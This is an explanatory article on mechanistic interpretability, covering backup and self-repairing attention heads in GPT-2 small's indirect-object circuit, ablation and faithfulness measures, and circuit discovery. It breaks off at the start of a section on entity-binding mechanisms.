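# Backup, redundant and input-dependent mechanisms in neural networks, and how to judge whether two networks use the same algorithm

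## Circuits, algorithms and the assumption of one method per network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers by studying its weights and internal activity. A study usually describes a single procedure that the network uses for a task, such as adding numbers or picking a name out of a sentence. But many networks have backup components that matter only after other components are damaged, combine several procedures to produce one answer, or use different procedures for different inputs.

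This complicates comparing two networks, which has practical uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that if a small model works in the same way as a large one, researchers can study the small model and apply the result to the large one, using far fewer resources. But they first need to define "works in the same way", which is hard when each network works in more than one way.

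### Inside a transformer

Most of the cases concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. At each token position, the network keeps a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its own output. If x is the stream before an attention layer and h1, h2 and so on are its heads, the stream afterwards is x + h1(x) + h2(x) + ...

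An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier token a weight, uses these weights to combine what the stream holds at those tokens, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model and one of the most closely studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

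Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can ask how much one head adds to the score of a particular word. But every later component takes the whole sum as input, so deleting a head changes the input to all of them and may change what they add.

### Behaviour, algorithm, mechanism and circuit

Sun and Toneva built a task that shows why comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to judge whether two networks use the same algorithm. A network receives ten numbers and must report whether they are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. It could sort the numbers and check the result against 1 to 10. It could also count to find repeats, since ten numbers drawn from 1 to 10 are a rearrangement exactly when none repeats. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy, so their answers alone would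 do little to distinguish them.

Two networks can solve the same problem with different algorithms, or abstract step-by-step procedures. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, illustrate this distinction with birds, which all face the same aerodynamic problem, though some species flap and others soar.

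*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables each computed from earlier ones, whose normal output matches the task. The model also determines what the output would be if an intermediate variable were set to the value it would have on a different input. For example, if the sorted list inside a sorting program is replaced with the sorted list from another input, the program gives the answer for that other input. A counting program has no sorted list to replace. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) base their account of faithful interpretation on this kind of test, so an algorithm must match a network's inner workings and not just plausibly explain its outputs.

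Here, a mechanism is one causal way that a particular network gets from input to answer, and an algorithm is what a mechanism implements. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as the "what" and the circuit as the "where". Algorithms, mechanisms and circuits do not match one to one. Two mechanisms in different layers might implement the same sorting algorithm, and removing one could leave the other running. Several circuits can also carry out a single mechanism, for instance when one circuit search keeps an unnecessary connection and another drops it.

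### Ablation, interchange and two kinds of evidence

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a network should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, along with an algorithm that suffices for it. The algorithm collects the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other, because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

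To find which parts produce that difference, researchers ablate them, that is, remove their contributions. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a repeat has occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another single input, so the component takes only values it really produces.

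An interchange intervention uses the same substitution to learn what a part of the network encodes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting internal values from a run on "The Louvre is in" moves the output towards "Paris", the replaced part carried the identity of the landmark. Inserting values from an Italian version of the first sentence would instead show which parts encode the language of the text. To test whether the network uses a particular algorithm, a researcher makes the matching swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they agree.

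The second input therefore partly determines which task is being tested. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that if the altered IOI sentence contains a randomly chosen name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, rather than simply producing the right name.

Substitution can run in two directions. Noising puts values from the altered input into a normal run; if the behaviour breaks, the replaced part was necessary. Denoising puts normal values into a run on the altered input; if the right answer comes back, the restored part was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates that the two tests can disagree, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the case in which contributions sum. Suppose the answer depends on components A and B:

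| How A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both needed | Answer breaks | No effect |
| OR: either is enough | No effect | Answer returns |
| ADDER: contributions sum | Answer weakens | Answer partly returns |

Most circuit searches rely on noising, which can miss both inputs to an OR gate. Noising A alone changes nothing, and neither does noising B alone, so each looks irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every connection of the AND and ADDER gates but only one connection from each OR gate. A search that favors small circuits will therefore discard the OR gate's other branch.

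### The faithfulness score

For a whole circuit, the usual test is to keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues use this score:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "empty" is the network with all components ablated. Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the empty one −0.5 (a slight preference for the wrong name) and the circuit 2.7. Then f = (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the empty network's score and the full network's. f can also be below 0 or above 1. For example, a circuit that omits components that work against the right answer might score 3.9, which gives f = 1.1.

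An average of this kind doesn't show how the shortfall is distributed across inputs. If the full network scores 3.5 and the empty network scores −0.5 on each of 100 sentences, a circuit that falls slightly short on every sentence, scoring 2.7, has an f of 0.8. A circuit that matches the full network exactly on 80 sentences but only scores −0.5 on the other 20 also has an f of 0.8, even though it doesn't account for the network's performance on those 20 at all.

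The score also tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher has to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the network has an OR gate, it may still answer correctly through the branch that the circuit left out.

### How discovery arrives at one circuit

Automated circuit discovery mostly follows the same steps. A researcher assembles inputs that represent the task and pairs each with an altered version. For each input, a program scores every connection by measuring how much the output changes when that connection is ablated, or by using gradients to estimate the change more quickly. It averages the scores over all inputs, ranks the connections, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, is typical. It averages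 over 500 input pairs and adjusts the circuit's size to reach 85% faithfulness. It also repeats the search with five random seeds, which is a good check that a fresh sample of data gives a similar circuit but does not test whether the inputs within a sample share a mechanism.

The central objection in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) is that averaging over inputs treats every input as an instance of the same computation. The routine returns at most one circuit whatever the network does, so it presupposes one method per task and cannot test that assumption. For example, suppose head A scores 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, head B does the reverse, and head C scores 0.5 on every input. All three average 0.5, so the average doesn't show that A and B are each active on only half the inputs.

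Rai and colleagues tested whether faithfulness would reveal a mixture by building a dataset that was half arithmetic ("10 + 50 =") and half entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits found on each task alone failed on the other. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit found on the mixed data scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as the arithmetic circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Only 2% of its connections were in neither of the separate circuits, so high faithfulness is not evidence of a single mechanism.

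Sums and boxes are clearly different tasks, and the experiment does not show how often the inputs of an ordinary task differ in this way. Rai and colleagues list several tasks, including IOI, for which other researchers have reported more than one mechanism.

Circuits for different inputs to the same task can share most of their components, which seems to favour the assumption, but the shared components may be general-purpose. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, over six tasks and five models. They then measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the median was 88.6%. But the recurring components were largely the same for every task. With the same scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit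 reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For single neurons, the median was only 3.9%.

The choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks.

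### Four departures from one method

A circuit can be incomplete or unstable for quite different reasons, and these reasons have different implications for whether two networks use the same algorithm.

A network may have a dormant backup mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that take over copying the name only after the heads that normally do it are ablated. Two networks could run the same mechanism on every ordinary input even though only one has a backup. After the same ablation, the network without the backup would fail and the other would keep working. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on whether "use" includes what a network would do after damage. Backups also distort the measurements used to compare networks. If a head adds 2 units to the logit difference and its backup adds 1 unit when the head is ablated, the measured drop is only 1 unit, half the head's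 actual contribution.

Mechanisms can also be active together, each adding to the same answer, as in an ADDER gate. Suppose mechanism A supplies 60% of the logit difference in one network and 40% in another, and mechanism B supplies the rest. Both networks use both mechanisms on every input, but naming each network after its larger contributor would give them different labels. A modest shift in the measured contributions, perhaps just from switching from zero to mean ablation, could then make the labels match.

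When a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, a single mechanism may compute the whole answer on any one input, and the mixture appears only across the dataset. The overall share of each mechanism is then a poor guide to whether two networks use the same algorithm. One network might use mechanism A for short sums and B for long ones, while another does the opposite. If short and long sums are equally common, both networks use each mechanism half the time, but they never handle the same sum in the same way. Averaged importance scores also can't distinguish this case from one where the mechanisms are active together, as the example of the three heads with an average of 0.5 showed.

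The last possibility is that the network does one thing that researchers can describe in several ways. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and enumerated the candidate explanations. Many circuits reproduced the network without error, single circuits had several valid interpretations, and both of the algorithms they tried reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The tests are probably too permissive to pick out one explanation, since such a small network is unlikely to run all of these as separate mechanisms.

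Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in real language models. They took a copying task, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family. In the largest model, the average overlap in connections was 0.39 between two circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.37 between circuits from different bands. They then ran transfer tests, which take what a search found on one kind of input and evaluate it on another. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

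The tests could detect a real difference, since the same procedure found the split in six small transformers that relied on separate components for each rule of an artificial two-rule task. It did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so some specialisation could exist there.

Surplus descriptions make two networks look less alike than they are, whereas backups, joint mechanisms and separate routes can make them look more alike. Searching the same network twice can even yield two circuits that share fewer than half of their connections.

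## Backup attention heads and self-repair after ablation

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues mapped in 2022. The task is to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once, such as "Mary" when "John" appears twice. GPT-2 small is now very old and small, but researchers still test new methods on its IOI circuit because they know it so well. A 2026 re-analysis measured how much each group of heads contributes before and after ablation.

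### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. This method takes what a head computes on a sentence with three unrelated names and feeds it to one chosen destination, such as the output or a later group of heads. Other heads still receive the head's normal output. If the logit difference falls, the head was passing useful information to that destination. The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

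The earliest part of the circuit detects that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", two duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads get the same information indirectly. Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns, so after "A B ... A" they make "B" more likely. They depend on previous token heads, which record at each token what the token before it was. At the second "John", an induction head therefore attends to "went", the word after the first "John". In IOI, its output is used to mark where the first "John" was, not to predict "went".

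At the last token of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then attend mostly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. They pass on what the earlier heads wrote there, which steers later heads away from "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. They used altered sentences to separate the two and found that the position mattered more. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop from altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

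Finally, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Their average attention to the right name is 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a single name and looked at which words it would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and guessed that they protect the network from very confident mistakes.

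If the network depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of each passage, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, up from 0.7% on normal IOI sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John, whose name was already repeated, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

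The circuit covers only part of the computation. It includes no MLP blocks, although ablating all of them after the first layer left the network unable to do the task. It also explains only why the network prefers one name to another, which is less than explaining why it gives the right answer. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of IOI prompts right, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. The figure is probably lower because the paper required "Mary" to be the most probable of all words, not just more probable than "John".

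### Removing the name movers

Several classes in the circuit contain heads that do nearly the same thing. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the three they had identified. They expected the logit difference to fall sharply, but it fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated network, they found that other heads were now directly promoting the right name.

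"Interpretability in the Wild" labels the eight heads with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact network, four of them behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the second. The cutoff at eight was a choice, so other heads may also contribute to the repair.

The backups exposed a weakness in the usual faithfulness test. The full circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the network's logit difference. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the network's score, although it left out everything that happens when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For any set of heads K in the circuit, they compared the circuit without K to the whole network without K:

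incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. If K is the set of name mover heads, a circuit with no backup heads loses most of its score while the full network keeps most of its score, so the gap is large.

The 26-head circuit passed this test when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. It failed when a search picked the heads in K one at a time to maximize the gap. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the sets that caused it mixed heads from several classes. The network therefore has backup mechanisms besides the backup name movers.

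### Direct and total effect

The failed ablation shows that there are two reasonable ways to measure how much a head matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguished them in *The Hydra Effect* using standard terms from the study of causation. The direct effect of changing a component is how much the output changes when every other component keeps its original value, and the total effect is how much it changes when later components are free to respond.

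One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component should also disrupt later components that depend on it. Self-repair makes it smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as follows:

self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

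Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for the name movers in GPT-2 small. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the logit difference.

| Part of the network | Intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
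| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The groups do not add up exactly to the last row, since components other than attention heads also contribute.)

The name movers directly contribute 2.52, or 98% of the logit difference, but ablating them reduces the logit difference by only 0.28, or 11%. Their mixture weight could therefore be 98% or 11%, depending on whether one measures their direct contribution or the effect of ablating them. Wang and colleagues found a 5% reduction from ablation, probably because they used different sentences and mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

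After ablation, the backup heads' contribution to the logit difference roughly triples, rising by 1.1. This is only about half of the repair, since the contribution of the 133 other heads rises by about 1.2. The backups already contribute 0.57 before ablation, more than a fifth of the intact logit difference, so the term "dormant" is only loosely accurate.

Gong and colleagues then ablated the name movers and the backups together. This did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone. If their contributions added, as in an ADDER gate, the ratio would be 1. With a perfect OR gate, neither ablation alone would do any damage, and the ratio would have no upper limit. The name movers and backups therefore behave like something between an ADDER gate and an OR gate.

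### Copy suppression by the negative heads

The two negative heads account for much of the repair that the backup heads do not. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the network's output remained.

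The same behaviour occurs in IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the negative heads lower its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves much less to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering it. McDougall and colleagues divided each later head's change in contribution by the total change across later components. By this measure, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

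The backup heads, in contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to it more and copy it themselves. The trigger for this is only partly understood. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly promotes "Mary" from the signal that the backups receive from the name movers. This made little difference to most backups, so they must be responding to something else in the signal.

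The 39% counts as self-repair under the formula, but it occurs because an opposing contribution disappears, not because another component takes over from the name movers. Treating all self-repair as evidence of a backup mechanism would therefore overstate how many mechanisms GPT-2 small has in a comparison with another network.

Some evidence supports the guess that negative heads prevent overconfidence. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident in its predictions to underconfident. They note that this could be incidental, and that the heads may have formed simply to counter crude copying by earlier layers.

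### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to ablate the right three heads and then looked for replacements by hand. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method, which they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. A researcher supplies a set of main components S, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u twice, once in the intact network and once with S already ablated. The score is the growth in the effect:

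score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z_0 − z_u)

Here z is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and the subscript shows what has been ablated (0 means nothing). E measures the size of the logit changes by their variance, with each word weighted by the probability the intact network gave it, averaged over inputs. Variance is a sensible choice because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probabilities, and such a change has zero variance.

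A head that matters equally before and after the ablation of S scores zero, however important it is. A backup head scores high because it matters little before the ablation and much more afterward. Scoring requires no labels and only a modest amount of compute. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, excluding the name movers, and scoring them takes 283 passes over the test sentences.

Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head as long as the network is intact. Their example is a network with this output:

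output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a contribution to the logits that either the main component or the backup can supply, q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is ablated, and b is the backup's activity, normally 1. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablation and gradients both give the backup a score of zero. They give the same score to a head that has the same activity but plays no part in the formula. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes w, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

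They also show that the growth in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the ablated set. If the set contains one main component, the interaction is the effect of ablating that component and the head together, minus the effects of ablating each alone. If it contains three, the sum also includes the head's interactions with two or three of them at once. CoAx measures the total without calculating each interaction separately. A version that added up only the interactions with single name movers needed twice as many passes and did slightly worse.

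### How well the method works

Gong and colleagues checked whether CoAx ranks the eight known backup heads above the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking of heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
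| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

The AUC makes CoAx's ranking look more accurate than it is. There are so many other heads that only four of the eight backup heads ranked in CoAx's top eight, and about six ranked in its top 20.

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any comparable damage to the network. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the performance loss and output change caused by ablation. Using these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is below chance.

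Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by ablating the name movers, and CoAx also ablates them, so testing CoAx against that list may be circular. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact network. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the output, and three of them were also on the original list. CoAx identified these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

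Ablating the name movers while forcing chosen heads to keep producing their original output tests whether the backups' response matters. With the eight known backups fixed this way, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than with the ablation alone. The further drop was 0.90 for CoAx's top eight heads and averaged 0.27 for eight random heads, with large variation.

They also added heads to an incomplete circuit to test whether it would then respond to damage as the whole network does. They measured the gap between how much the circuit and the network each lose when the name movers are ablated. This gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads added, and 0.50 with random heads added. Adding the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation lowered it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore match a network's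 response to damage fairly well even when most of the heads added to it are the wrong ones.

The impossibility proof covers only scores based on one head's activity, gradient and ablation effect, and it assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant. In GPT-2 small, the intact network contains good clues about which heads are backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96, because the backups' average attention to it is 0.19, against 0.03 for other heads. Ranking them by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93. So a researcher who already understands the main mechanism may be able to spot likely backups without ablating anything, but would still need ablation to check that they take over.

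Evidence from outside IOI is weaker. In 12 tests on four groups of heads, including S-inhibition and induction heads, Gong and colleagues compared each remaining head's CoAx score with how much repair that head actually contributed. The correlation was positive in 11 tests, but the average was only 0.12. They also tested eight other models from six families on continuing repeated random sequences. Adding heads chosen by CoAx improved the circuit more than adding random heads in all eight models, and more than adding the model's next strongest induction heads in five.

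### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Dropout could favor backups because the network is trained to perform well even when some of its parts are missing.

McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed.

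In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the most likely word, but lower it less when an earlier attention layer is ablated. The negative heads in GPT-2 small behave similarly.

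Which of the two responses contributes more depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP blocks that had stopped subtracting from the score. Repair was strongest after ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

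Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small, since the two models differ in many other ways. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components, which would also favour backups.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models. They used ordinary text, which is a broader test than IOI sentences or factual prompts. For Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head on a million tokens from the model's training data. Because a head matters for only a few words, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

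Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. Ablating a single head in Pythia-410M could lower the right word's score by the head's full direct effect on one token and by almost nothing on another. On some tokens the score rose. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring, because an important head will usually still look important after ablation. But a search for important heads could wrongly leave out borderline ones.

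Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In this model, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run side by side, so no head or MLP block comes after the last layer's heads. What remains is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the network converts it to logits. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream smaller. The divisor then falls from S to a smaller number S′, and everything that is left gets larger:

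change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller, although no other component has changed what it does.

On average, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. That figure is only a rough guide, because on some tokens the rescaling was larger than the head's entire direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%. The figure also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all tokens with zero ablation.

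A few neurons in the MLP blocks also contribute to self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP block, often made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. It was not always the same neuron. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. This looks more like many neurons that each lower the scores of particular words than like a fixed backup circuit.

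### A second mechanism, a side effect or an artefact

Self-repair could occur because networks have backup mechanisms. It could also be a side effect of normalisation, or an artefact of putting a network into a state that no real input would produce. Each explanation could account for a different part of the repair.

Normalisation explains much of the repair on ordinary text but little of what the backup heads do in IOI. When Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with every LayerNorm divisor fixed at its original value, the backup heads' effect still grew 81% as much as before, and the AUC for distinguishing them from other heads rose to 0.983.

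The possibility of an artefact is harder to rule out. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but changed their minds after finding the effect of LayerNorm. They warn that other cases may also turn out to be uninteresting results of an unnatural intervention. Two of Gong and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation for the backup heads. Using CoAx, they found the backups with zero, mean and resample ablation and with random noise, with AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974. The backups also responded to partial ablation. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4%, and it kept rising steadily to 15% as they removed the rest. An effect that arose only in extreme states would probably appear more suddenly.

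Rushing and Nanda also observed the backup heads copying names on some ordinary text in a network with nothing ablated. In the same setting, they could make the backups copy names by giving them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This suggests that the backups are ordinary name-copying heads that copy little in IOI sentences because earlier heads have already copied the name.

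Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair to the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves on a running guess at the next word. A signal that some task needs doing stays in the residual stream until a head does it, so if the first head is missing, a later one can still act on the signal. The hypothesis would explain self-repair without parts that exist only as backups, but it does not fit every case. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that previous token and induction heads are not repaired. A later layer also has difficulty redoing a chain of steps like the one leading to the S-inhibition heads.

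Recovery from damaged inputs might be seen as a natural form of self-repair, since it involves no ablation. Garg and Beck (2026) studied it in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* by deleting, replacing and misspelling words in prompts to five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8". The larger of these still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted.

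To see how the network handles corrupted numbers, researchers restored values from the undamaged sequence one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. A few layers later, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the end the answer depended almost entirely on the final position. The network seems to use information from the numbers that are still correct.

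A network can recover from a damaged input without a backup. The sequence "2, 4, ?, 8" still contains enough information to work out the rule, and the usual mechanism may use it. Garg and Beck did not test whether some heads do more on a damaged input because others do less, and they treat this kind of recovery as distinct from self-repair after ablation. Their results show that networks tolerate missing information, but provide no evidence that dormant heads take over on natural inputs.

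The backup name movers are probably real and not just a product of ablation, but "second mechanism" is too strong a description. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues describe, the backups rely on the same duplicate detection and S-inhibition heads as the name movers, and take over only the final copying step. A second algorithm would have to arrive at "Mary" in some other way, for instance without first detecting that "John" is repeated.

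## Entity binding: three mechanisms combined in one answer

The backup heads in GPT-2 small take over one step of a single method, but on some other tasks an undamaged network uses several methods at once. The clearest case is entity binding, keeping track of which things in a text belong together. A language model must have linked "pie" to "Ann" to answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models retrieve the linked word through three mechanisms, whose influence depends on where the answer is in the text.

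### Three ways to find the linked word

A clause such as "Ann loves pie" forms a group. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that models answer a question like "Who loves pie?" by position. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in, say, the second group, then looks up the person in that group. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some of the earlier experiments used only two or three groups, and that in those with seven, position predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

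Whatever the model needs to find the answer has to reach the last token of the prompt. The three mechanisms differ in what they bring there:

- The positional mechanism brings the number of the group, and the model retrieves the answer from that group.
- The lexical mechanism brings the word in the question, and the model retrieves the answer from the group that contains this word.
- The reflexive mechanism brings a pointer to the answer's own token, and the model follows the pointer.

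The reflexive mechanism exists because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before "pie", so it can't record at "Ann" that she goes with pie, and a later search for a token marked "pie" would not find her. It can, however, store a pointer to "Ann" at the token "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Ann". This seems circular, because the pointer already identifies the answer, but the model stored it before it reached the question.

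### Making the mechanisms disagree

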